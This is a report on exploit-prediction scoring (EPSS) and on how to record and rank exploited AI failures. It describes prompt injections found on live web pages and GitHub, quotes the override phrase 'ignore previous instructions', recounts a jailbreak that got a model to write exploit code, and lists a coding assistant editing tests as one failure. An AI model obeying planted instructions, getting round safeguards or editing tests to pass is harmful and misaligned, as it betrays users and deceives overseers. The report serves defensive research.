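The researchers measured each feature's influence with SHAP values, which split each score into a contribution from every feature. Public exploit code was the most influential family of features. The most influential single feature was the number of references in the CVE entry, followed by the phrases "remote attacker" and "code execution" and then by an exploit in Exploit-DB. A long list of references probably reflects how much attention people have paid to a vulnerability, though it may not make the vulnerability easier to attack.

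Attackers keep returning to the same vulnerabilities, which weakens the test even though the data was split by time. The final model was trained on vulnerabilities that were under attack in 2022, then tested on whether attackers would exploit any of the same vulnerabilities in December. Some of the 82% coverage may therefore come from recognising attacks that were already under way, which is easier than predicting new ones.

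### Versions 4 and 5

EPSS version 3 became slightly less accurate over the two years after its release, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Version 4 added new kinds of evidence, including malware and attacks detected on individual computers. By then, sensors were recording exploitation of about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version, which FIRST has published since 15 June 2026. Version 5 covers more than 318,000 CVEs and is better at identifying which published exploit code signals danger.

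| Version | Scores published from | Features | Test month | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 16 | December 2022 | 0.300 |
| 2 | Early 2022 | 1,164 | December 2022 | 0.429 |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 | December 2022 | 0.779 |
| 4 | March 2025 | not stated | May 2026 | 0.514 |
| 5 | June 2026 | not stated | May 2026 | 0.633 |

For versions 4 and 5, the company describes its measure only in general terms, but the description fits the area under the same curve. A high score was harder to get in version 4's test than in version 3's, because the evidence of exploitation had changed and a random ranking would have scored only 0.025, so the fall from 0.779 to 0.514 does not show that version 4 was worse. Version 5 improved on version 4 by 23%, and this comparison is fair because both used the same data, although the developer ran the test itself and used a single date.

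### Reading a score

EPSS gives each CVE a probability and a percentile, which people easily confuse. The percentile is the share of CVEs with a lower score. When GitHub (2024) added EPSS to its vulnerability database, it illustrated the difference with a 90.5% probability at the 95th percentile. Real probabilities at that percentile are much lower. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo, 2024) found that 95% of CVEs had a probability below 10% in October 2023, so a CVE at the 95th percentile had about a 10% chance of exploitation activity. Someone who read its percentile as a probability would have overestimated the danger more than ninefold.

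The percentile is useful for estimating workload. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* points out that subtracting it from 100% gives the share of all CVEs at or above that score. A threshold at the 95th percentile selects 5% of all CVEs, but it may select a larger or smaller share of a company's own list, depending on the software the company runs.

No threshold is right for everyone. The 0.36 in the table above gives version 3 its highest F1 score, a kind of average that weights coverage and efficiency equally. A company that would rather make unnecessary repairs than miss an attack should use a lower threshold, perhaps 0.088. A team that can make only 50 repairs a month can skip the threshold and fix the 50 vulnerabilities with the highest scores. Anyone who sets a threshold should recheck it whenever the version changes, because the threshold with the highest F1 score was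 0.20 for version 1, 0.16 for version 2 and 0.36 for version 3. Mell and colleagues also saw the scores of individual vulnerabilities jump on the days when FIRST switched versions.

A probability is also only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that attackers exploit about 10% of the vulnerabilities with a score of 10%. Jacobs and colleagues plotted forecasts against outcomes and found a close match. They also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, of 0.016, where 0 is perfect. Exploitation is rare, so even a crude forecast gets a low score. Giving every CVE the same 4% probability would score about 0.039, and EPSS reduces that error by more than half.

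### How monthly probabilities accumulate

A low score can still add up to a substantial risk if a company leaves a vulnerability unrepaired for a long time. In their paper on Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), Mell and Spring propose a way to calculate the probability that someone has exploited a vulnerability at any point since its first EPSS score. They divide the time into windows of 30 days and take the score at the start of each one:

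LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the probability that nobody exploits the vulnerability in that window. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that nobody exploits it in any window, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the probability that somebody exploits it at least once. If the last window is incomplete, its score counts in proportion to the days that have passed.

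Suppose a vulnerability scores 2% in each of 12 windows, close to the zlib flaw's score, and the windows are independent. The probability that nobody exploits it over the year is 0.98¹², or 78.5%, so the probability that someone does is about 21.5%. Mell and Spring include a real example, CVE-2023-1730, which is a flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy. Its score never rose above 16% in the windows they used, but its LEV probability after 19 months was 70%.

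Treating each month as independent is a strong assumption. A 2% score could mean that every vulnerability of a certain kind has a 2% chance of being exploited each month. It could also mean that attackers exploit the same 2% of these vulnerabilities every month and ignore the rest, in which case the chance over a year is still 2%. Real vulnerabilities probably fall somewhere in between, since attackers often return to the same ones.

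Mell and Spring consider their result a lower bound, because an attack makes further attacks more likely and EPSS does not account for earlier attacks. But a vulnerability that has gone a year without an attack is less likely than similar ones to be attacked for the first time next month. EPSS does not account for this either, which would make LEV too high. When Mell and Spring added up the LEV probabilities of all CVEs, they estimated that 14.6% had been exploited, more than twice the 6% that Cyentia found in sensor records. For CVEs published since March 2023, the estimate was only 1.5%, which they attribute to attackers having had less time to exploit them. They caution that the older EPSS data contain more errors, and that the formula could amplify errors if it wrongly assumes independence. Either problem could help explain the gap with Cyentia's figure. Mell and Spring acknowledge that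 LEV's margin of error is unknown and have asked companies for data to test it.

The same formula works for several vulnerabilities in one month. If a server has 50 independent vulnerabilities, each with a score of 2%, there is a 64% chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them somewhere in the world. The formula does not give the chance of an attack on that server.

### Whether scores rise before attacks become known

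If EPSS gives early warning, scores should be high before a vulnerability enters the KEV catalogue. Parla checked the 90 vulnerabilities with CVSS scores of 9 or more that CISA added between March 2023 and July 2024. Nearly all of those from 2022 or earlier already had high EPSS scores. But attackers had been exploiting some of them for years, so the high scores may not have been foresight. For example, a flaw in the data-processing program Apache Flink had a score of 90% for more than a year before CISA listed it in May 2024, but a security company had reported widespread attacks on it in the winter of 2020–21.

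The other 57 vulnerabilities dated from 2023 or later. Forty-two of them had consistently low scores, mostly below 10%, before CISA listed them. Six more had scores of around 36% that jumped the day after the listing, as expected from a model that uses KEV as a feature. CISA listed four on the day they became public, too soon for any warning. Parla also found that, of all 250 vulnerabilities CISA added in the period, regardless of CVSS score, more than two thirds had EPSS scores below 36% just before the listing. Parla concludes that EPSS appears to trail exploitation rather than predict it.

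That is too strong a general conclusion. Like the KEV test by Koscinski and colleagues, Parla's study covers only vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit, so it cannot show how many false alarms another method would have raised. Parla also sets a demanding threshold for EPSS. A vulnerability with a 9% score would have been among the first 14,000 or so repairs in the 2023 test, yet Parla counts it as a miss.

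In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) designed a fairer comparison. They took the CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed each one's CVSS and EPSS scores as of 30 days after publication. They removed any already in KEV and selected the top 5% of the rest under each system, or 1,919 vulnerabilities. Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the vulnerabilities to KEV. The EPSS selection included 16 of the 40, and the CVSS selection included five. So many vulnerabilities tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 that most of the CVSS selection depended on how the researchers broke the ties, but even the most favorable tie-breaking would have included only nine.

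The result for January to March 2026 was less clear. CVSS found four of 11 and EPSS found three, but different tie-breaking could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five. Both comparisons used version 4, so they do not test the current model.

These results suggest that EPSS is a better guide than CVSS, but much weaker for new vulnerabilities than the 2023 evaluation implied. Its coverage in 2025 was 40%, and 21 of the 40 vulnerabilities were on neither list. Fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it flagged entered KEV, although KEV includes only some exploited vulnerabilities and can list them long after the first attack.

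EPSS scores gave a successful warning for one of the vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-68613, which became public on 19 December 2025. A week later its score was only 3.5%, but that put it in the top 5%. By day 30 the score was 64%, and CISA added the flaw to KEV on 11 March 2026.

### What the data leave out

EPSS can be trained only on attacks that its suppliers' sensors detect. A signature-based sensor misses any attack that has no signature. Many sensors sit where a company's network meets the internet, so they are poorly placed to detect attacks on cars, medical devices or industrial machinery. Jacobs and colleagues say, for example, that a flaw in the remote keys of certain cars is unlikely ever to appear in their data. A low score for such a flaw is therefore weak evidence about whether thieves use it. The sensors also cannot distinguish criminals from researchers testing for a flaw, though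 the team believes that researchers account for little of the activity.

The models' input features have errors too. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *AEAS*, examined more than 600 pieces of supposed exploit code for 47 vulnerabilities and found that only 51.4% could do what they were meant to. A model that is only given whether such code exists would treat working and broken exploits alike.

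Outsiders cannot fully check the model because the records of attacks belong to private companies, eight of them as of March 2024. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that nobody outside knows exactly what goes into a score. Parla encountered this problem with CVE-2024-21762, a flaw in Fortinet's security products. Its EPSS score stayed near zero throughout the six months after publication, even though it was in KEV and Fortinet supplies data to EPSS. Parla suspected a blind spot but could not investigate it.

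EPSS also doesn't account for a company's own systems, so two companies get the same score for the same vulnerability even if one has exposed the affected program to the internet and the other runs it on a closed network. Parla suggests publishing three scores for each vulnerability, one each for systems on the internet, on an open private network and on a closed network. The data to calculate them may not exist, since most sensors are on the internet. For now, each company has to adjust the score itself.

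Attackers could in theory also take advantage of the model. They might post fake exploit code to distract defenders, or choose low-scoring vulnerabilities because they expect companies to leave them unpatched. Jacobs and colleagues had seen no evidence of either by 2023.

### What an exploit prediction model needs

EPSS depends on each vulnerability having a stable identifier. Sensors, exploit archives and vulnerability databases all use CVE numbers, so a program can match an attack that Fortinet recorded with code on GitHub and a description in the NVD. Since version 2, EPSS has only been able to score flaws that have a CVE number. Jailbreaks would be harder to label this way, because people can reword the same trick in many ways and someone has to decide which versions count as one failure.

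The model also needs thousands of labelled events. The first version used 921 exploited vulnerabilities, which were enough for 16 features, and later versions used far more of both. Because exploitation is rare, collecting those 921 examples meant tracking more than 25,000 vulnerabilities for a year each. The records have to include vulnerabilities that attackers ignored, since a model trained only on exploited ones cannot learn what sets them apart. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* describes a calibrated exploitation forecast as expensive to build, which is one reason so many security companies use EPSS instead of making their own.

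Finally, exploit prediction models need regular updates. The chance that a vulnerability will be exploited can change within a day when new exploit code appears, so EPSS recalculates its scores daily. The relationship between features and attacks also changes, more slowly, as attackers change their habits, and the EPSS team has had to retrain and replace the whole model every one to two years.

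## Recording which AI failures are exploited

To rank AI failures by exploitation, a team needs a list of failures, a list of attacks and a way to match the two. Software security teams match them by CVE number. Most AI model failures have no identifying number, and companies disagree about whether they should have one.

### The dispute over CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA regards a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a file that other software loads and runs. Under CVE rules, a vulnerability has to violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model usually violates none of these, because it is still applying its weights as designed. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where someone extracts secrets from a database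 by sending it commands through a website. The database works correctly, and the fault lies with the website that passes the commands on.

Before assigning a CVE to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case, since jailbreaks and adversarial inputs affect models in general. It allows one possible exception for weights that someone has backdoored by poisoning the training data, since users can look for the affected file and stop using it.

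This is a good reason not to issue a CVE for the general fact that people can jailbreak models, but it is less convincing for a particular jailbreak. The one that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5 was specific enough for Anthropic to train a classifier against it. NVIDIA could reply that the classifier belongs to the service around the model, so any CVE should too. The distinction makes little practical difference when people can reach a model only through its developer's service, because one company is responsible for both. It matters more for models that anyone can download. If a hundred companies build products on the same weights, NVIDIA's rule could produce a hundred CVEs for one weakness, or none if each company waits for another to report it.

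The people who run the CVE system lean towards NVIDIA's position. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVEs. It covers prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files, and the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs for its own products under a policy for technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program, so that AI security and cybersecurity develop together.

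Red Hat treats a weakness in the AI models it supplies as a security vulnerability if someone can use it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It classes unexpected behaviour that harms none of these, such as producing harmful content, as "AI safety". A jailbreak that yields a poison recipe therefore never enters Red Hat's list of vulnerabilities, however many people use it. Red Hat also doesn't change a severity rating when an exploit appears, so its ratings don't indicate whether a vulnerability has been exploited.

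Researchers who want a separate catalogue start from the behaviours that Red Hat excludes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, and Red Hat's exclusion uses almost the same wording. Longpre (2025) argues in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for shared reporting because jailbreaks that work on one company's model can also work on another's.

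In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they collect different information and classify harm in incompatible ways. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, and many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Their system, FLARE-AI, prepares a single report for every affected developer and database, though in July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, will review reports from FLARE-AI and can issue CVEs for them.

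The table applies the three approaches to one example of each kind of failure. The entries are inferences from the published rules, because none of the organisations has ruled on these cases.

| Failure | NVIDIA | Red Hat | Flaw catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken chatbot gives a poison recipe | CVE for the application, if any | "AI safety" issue | Included |
| Email assistant forwards invoices to a stranger | CVE for the application | Security vulnerability | Included |
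| Altered spam gets past a filter | CVE for the application, if any | Depends on the damage | Included |
| Coding assistant edits the tests | No CVE | Depends on the damage | Included |

The totals depend heavily on scope. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 1.57%, or roughly 2,010, concerned AI. About 1,340 of these were conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as the software that AI products depend on, and about 670 involved attacks on AI itself. A team that counted only the conventional flaws would miss a third of the AI-related CVEs. Even a count of all AI-related CVEs would leave out jailbreaks posted on social media and never reported.

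### What counts as one failure

Two teams that agree on scope can still get very different totals from the same evidence if they count different units. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for instructions aimed at AI systems at 1.2 billion web addresses and in two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts (separate sites and servers). The injections followed only 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections.

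The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. A template that told AI systems to write a story accounted for more injections than one that told them to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely (1,463 versus 1,023), but it appeared on only two hosts, while the other appeared on 1,018.

A record is most useful when it covers every attack that one repair would stop, because the ranking is for deciding what to repair. If a filter that blocks one wording of a jailbreak also blocks 40 variations, all 41 belong in one record. If five variations get through, they need a separate record. The same technique used against another company's model also needs its own record, because a different team has to fix it. Both records should name the same technique family so each team can find the other's evidence.

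EPSS predicts attempts to exploit software flaws, whether or not they succeed. To compare AI failures with software flaws, a team should therefore record the first known attempt to exploit each failure as well as the first known harm. For example, a malicious instruction on a web page is an attempt even if no model obeys it or no one is harmed.

### Sources of evidence and their biases

AI developers publish threat-intelligence reports about people they have caught misusing their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists several from OpenAI, including one on a covert Iranian influence operation in 2024 and two on malicious uses of its models in February and June 2025. Unlike outsiders, a developer can examine the conversations and the accounts behind them. But it sees only its own service, finds only the misuse that its monitoring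 detects, and chooses which cases to publish. It usually cannot see how people use an open model on their own computers.

Misuse doesn't always involve a model failure. A propagandist who asks a chatbot to translate an innocuous-looking post, for example, may not have to get past any safeguard. A threat report is evidence that someone exploited a failure only if it identifies what the model did that its developer meant to prevent.

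AI incident databases only include cases that someone noticed and made public, so they are likely to miss undetected thefts and attacks that victims never trace to a model. They can also include cases that were never malicious. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Academics had often staged these attacks, sometimes against products in use, and it was unclear who would want to carry them out in real life, so counting every ATLAS case as exploitation would overstate the danger.

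Bug-bounty submissions show what skilled people can do when a company invites them to look for failures. Google, for example, runs a reward programme for vulnerabilities in its AI products. Submissions depend on what a programme accepts and how much it pays. A programme that pays for reports of data theft but not of harmful text will receive few jailbreaks, even if criminals use them every day. Exploit-DB, a database of software exploits, has a similar bias. A bounty submission can establish when someone first reported a failure, but not that anyone exploited it.

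### Surveys of the live web

One advantage of prompt injection surveys over these other sources is that the researchers know how much material they searched. The main difficulty is distinguishing attacks from discussions of them. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 31,206 matches. They rejected about half after review, often because the text came from tutorials, code examples or articles about prompt injection.

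Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, tried a similar phrase search on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, but 116 of their 123 candidates were false positives. They then searched instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but not from AI agents. Among 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI agents. About two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items.

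Nakibly and Babo counted text as an attack only if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. The same distinction matters on the wider web, where many injections are defensive. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. Another 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, and 1,521 to improve the reputation of a person, product or website. Some injections had more than one purpose. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the system's own instructions.

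Both teams tested whether the injections worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks worked after the researchers removed hidden comments from the text. These were laboratory tests, so they cannot show whether any attack succeeded against its intended target.

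The surveys also omit places where an attacker might expect to do more damage, such as private email and company documents. In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that excludes most social media. It found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be small in absolute terms, such as from 25 pages to 33.

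### Sharing among developers

The best evidence may be in the information that developers share privately with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the industry group's members signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as the people behind an attack, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use it only for safety and security, which includes checking their own systems for the same weaknesses.

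In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute said the details of how companies were using the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* confirms that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities, but it gives no numbers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the shared jailbreaks attackers have used.

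The agreement focuses on a narrow set of risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so a deployer worried about refund fraud would probably learn little from it even as a member. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage, or if sharing a problem obliges them to report it to a regulator.

### How attackers work

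Before chatbots became widespread, researchers were asking how real attackers approach AI. Many academic attacks on classifiers use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's output. An attacker can use them to calculate which changes are most likely to fool the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that anyone outside research used gradients this way.

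They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no such case. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the phishers had used low-effort tricks that were decades old.

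That sample could easily have missed a successful gradient attack. A completely fooled detector would have confidently classified the page as safe, so the page would not have been among the uncertain ones sampled. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that attackers never use gradients.

Their other case studies help explain why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detection had four layers that combined machine learning with other methods, so fooling one model was not enough. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, which suggests that using fewer queries can take more of a person's time.

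Academic researchers had given little attention to such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Recent evidence mostly supports their view. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections were plain instructions to abandon the task and do something else. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that most prompts it sees on live websites resemble social engineering, such as a false claim that the instructions are a security update or a compliance test. Google found few advanced attacks and little sign that criminals were using the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*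 notes that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on multiple domains and suspected organised tooling.

Some attackers who use simple methods still prepare carefully. In one in five of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, the attacker named the target agent's real tools or output fields, and so had probably studied the project first. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with 24 separate injection attempts, apparently so that at least one would reach the model.

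The surveys are also better at finding simple attacks. A search for familiar English phrases would miss the strings of odd characters that Zou and colleagues computed from open models. Nakibly and Babo's method does not depend on wording, but it covers only GitHub. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that attackers use gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. One reason it gives is that outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients. That reason is weaker for chatbots, because an attacker can use an open model's gradients or copy a published string.

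### Attacks on the software around a model

Attackers can also compromise an AI product without influencing its model's behavior. For example, some model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain executable code. If a company loads a malicious file, the attacker's code runs before anyone types a prompt. NVIDIA and the advocates of a separate flaw catalogue can agree that this is an ordinary software vulnerability and should have a CVE.

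Exploitation of this kind is easier to document, because the flaws have CVEs and can enter the KEV catalogue. A flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, has been in the catalogue since May 2025. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 1% of the CVEs published in 2025 across all software. At that rate, they would have exploited about 13 of the 1,340 supply-chain CVEs in Maugeri's data. This is a rough guess, since AI servers may attract more or less attention from attackers than other software.

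The public evidence on exploiting model behaviour includes thousands of attempts but very few confirmed successes. Unit 42 reported a scam page that tried to persuade AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. The team knew of no earlier real attack of this kind, and of no confirmed case in which one had worked on a deployed system.

Successful attacks on model behaviour are hard to count because a jailbreak can look like an ordinary conversation, and usually only the developer or deployer has the records. There is no public list of confirmed exploited jailbreaks like the KEV list of exploited CVEs, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that these attacks seldom succeed. The evidence does support fixing exploited flaws in AI software as urgently as any other exploited CVE, without waiting for a new system of AI identifiers.

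Some attacks exploit failures in both the model and the application. More than half of the GitHub attacks targeted agents that sort bug reports, review code or run automated tests for a project, and such agents often have permission to change the code or run commands. The model fails by obeying the hidden text, and the application fails by giving these permissions to a model that reads strangers' messages. The team should record the model's behaviour as the failure, list the permissions under affected deployments, and add a CVE number if the application receives one.

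### A minimal record

A team can start with a spreadsheet that has one row for each failure. This is how it might record the scam advertisement if it ran an ad-review system and found in its own tests that the model obeyed the hidden text:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Internal number; no CVE |
| Technique family | Prompt injection hidden in a web page |
| Affected deployments | Ad-review system that reads the full page and can approve advertisements |
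| First report | December 2025, by Unit 42 |
| First exploitation | None confirmed; first known attempt reported December 2025 |
| Source and confidence | Security company's observations of live websites; high confidence in the attempt, no evidence of success |

The record is short because people have to fill it in. FLARE-AI makes a similar compromise, with six required fields and a longer form of up to 30 for people who can provide more detail. An internal number is enough to identify a failure at first, as long as it stays the same when the team rewords the description or finds another variation. The team can add public identifiers beside it.

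"None confirmed" should mean that somebody looked for exploitation and found none. If nobody has searched the logs, or the deployer does not keep any, the entry should be "unknown". Otherwise, the products with the worst monitoring will appear to have the safest failures. The team should also keep the records of unexploited failures, because a prediction model would need them for comparison.

The confidence rating should reflect how strong the evidence of exploitation is, not how alarming the failure is. A developer's account of an attack that caused identifiable harm could count as high confidence, while an unexplained loss that fits the technique could count as low. A researcher's successful demonstration does not belong in the exploitation field. The team should add new evidence with its date and keep the old entry, so that it can later check what it knew when it set its priorities.

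## Scoring scales for AI failures and what they measure

Public records of exploitation are too sparse to rank most AI failures, so several organisations have designed scales that rely on expert judgment. A dispute over one jailbreak in June 2026 made this work more urgent, because Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to describe the jailbreak's severity.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

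According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June. The order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

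The trigger was a report from Amazon. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon's researchers allegedly got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The government feared that malicious users could use this ability to threaten national security.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames Anthropic's response to problems with the release, so the government's complaint was partly about the company's conduct. Anthropic, however, called the bypass a borderline case involving routine defensive work. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstrations.

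CyberScoop reports that the controls ended after weeks of negotiation and an agreement to deploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, independently verified that the new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time.

Anthropic's tests of weaker models are relevant because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking Fable 5 if an easier model does the same job. But Anthropic had a strong stake in the result, and the tests covered only the demonstrations in the report. A technique that made Fable 5 find ordinary vulnerabilities might also have made it find some that no weaker model could. Ruling that out would require trying the same technique on much harder tasks.

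### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Within days of the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its partners on the project include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, so a chatbot that gives out a poison recipe is outside it. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

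| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Nothing new (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
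| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | Already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the model adds, and ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. Suppose a jailbreak takes a specialist dozens of attempts but then produces an exploit that would have taken an expert a month to write. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A one-line prompt that gives beginners slightly better help than a public tutorial would score low on capability gain and high on ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three.

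If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and classes the jailbreak as CJS-0, or "Informational", no matter how easy it is to find and use. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. Above CJS-0, the levels are low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4).

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Anthropic based the draft on its experience preventing misuse and on feedback from partners and the government, so these steps reflect judgment rather than measured harm.

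Adding the scores can also hide large differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might let a few skilled people exploit one critical flaw, while the second might give many people a little help with minor flaws. The rule about zero capability gain doesn't distinguish them because both give attackers something new.

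Anthropic's CJS, which it calls a severity scale, combines severity with exploitability. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker could do with a jailbreak. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could become a real problem. Discoverability can go from zero to the maximum overnight if someone posts a secret technique online, even though the model hasn't changed. A team that records only the final level can't tell whether a jailbreak has become more powerful or just better known.

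Anthropic also compares Fable 5 with existing tools when it decides what the model's safeguards should block. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests benefit both attackers and defenders. A request to find vulnerabilities is high-risk if other widely available models cannot find them and low-risk if they can. Anthropic aims to block the high-risk requests. It expects to allow many of the low-risk ones but still blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within this margin is relatively minor.

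Exploit development is in the high-risk category regardless of what other models can do. If Fable 5 wrote exploit code, as Amazon reported, that would count as a failure even if the capability gain was small, because Anthropic now lists exploit development among the behaviours it expects to block.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library. It compares a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021 with the same jailbreak today.

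For the 2021 case, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would take an attacker well beyond existing tools and score high on capability gain. The assessor would then score the other axes and add up the results. If the technique worked only for Log4Shell, breadth would score zero and reduce the total. But the assessor could still raise the final level, because the discovery of a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising it.

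Today, Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it, so a model that finds it gives an attacker nothing new. The capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both years, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

A CJS level needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison, because if another company releases an equally capable model, the jailbreak's capability gain could fall even if the developer fixes nothing. A developer that never rescores old jailbreaks may spend time fixing some that no longer give attackers an advantage.

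Criminals might still use a jailbreak rated CJS-0 simply because a jailbroken chatbot is more convenient than a scanner. Capability gain estimates how much ability attackers would lose if the developer fixed the jailbreak. It therefore helps developers choose which jailbreaks to fix, but it is a poor predictor of how many attacks a company will see.

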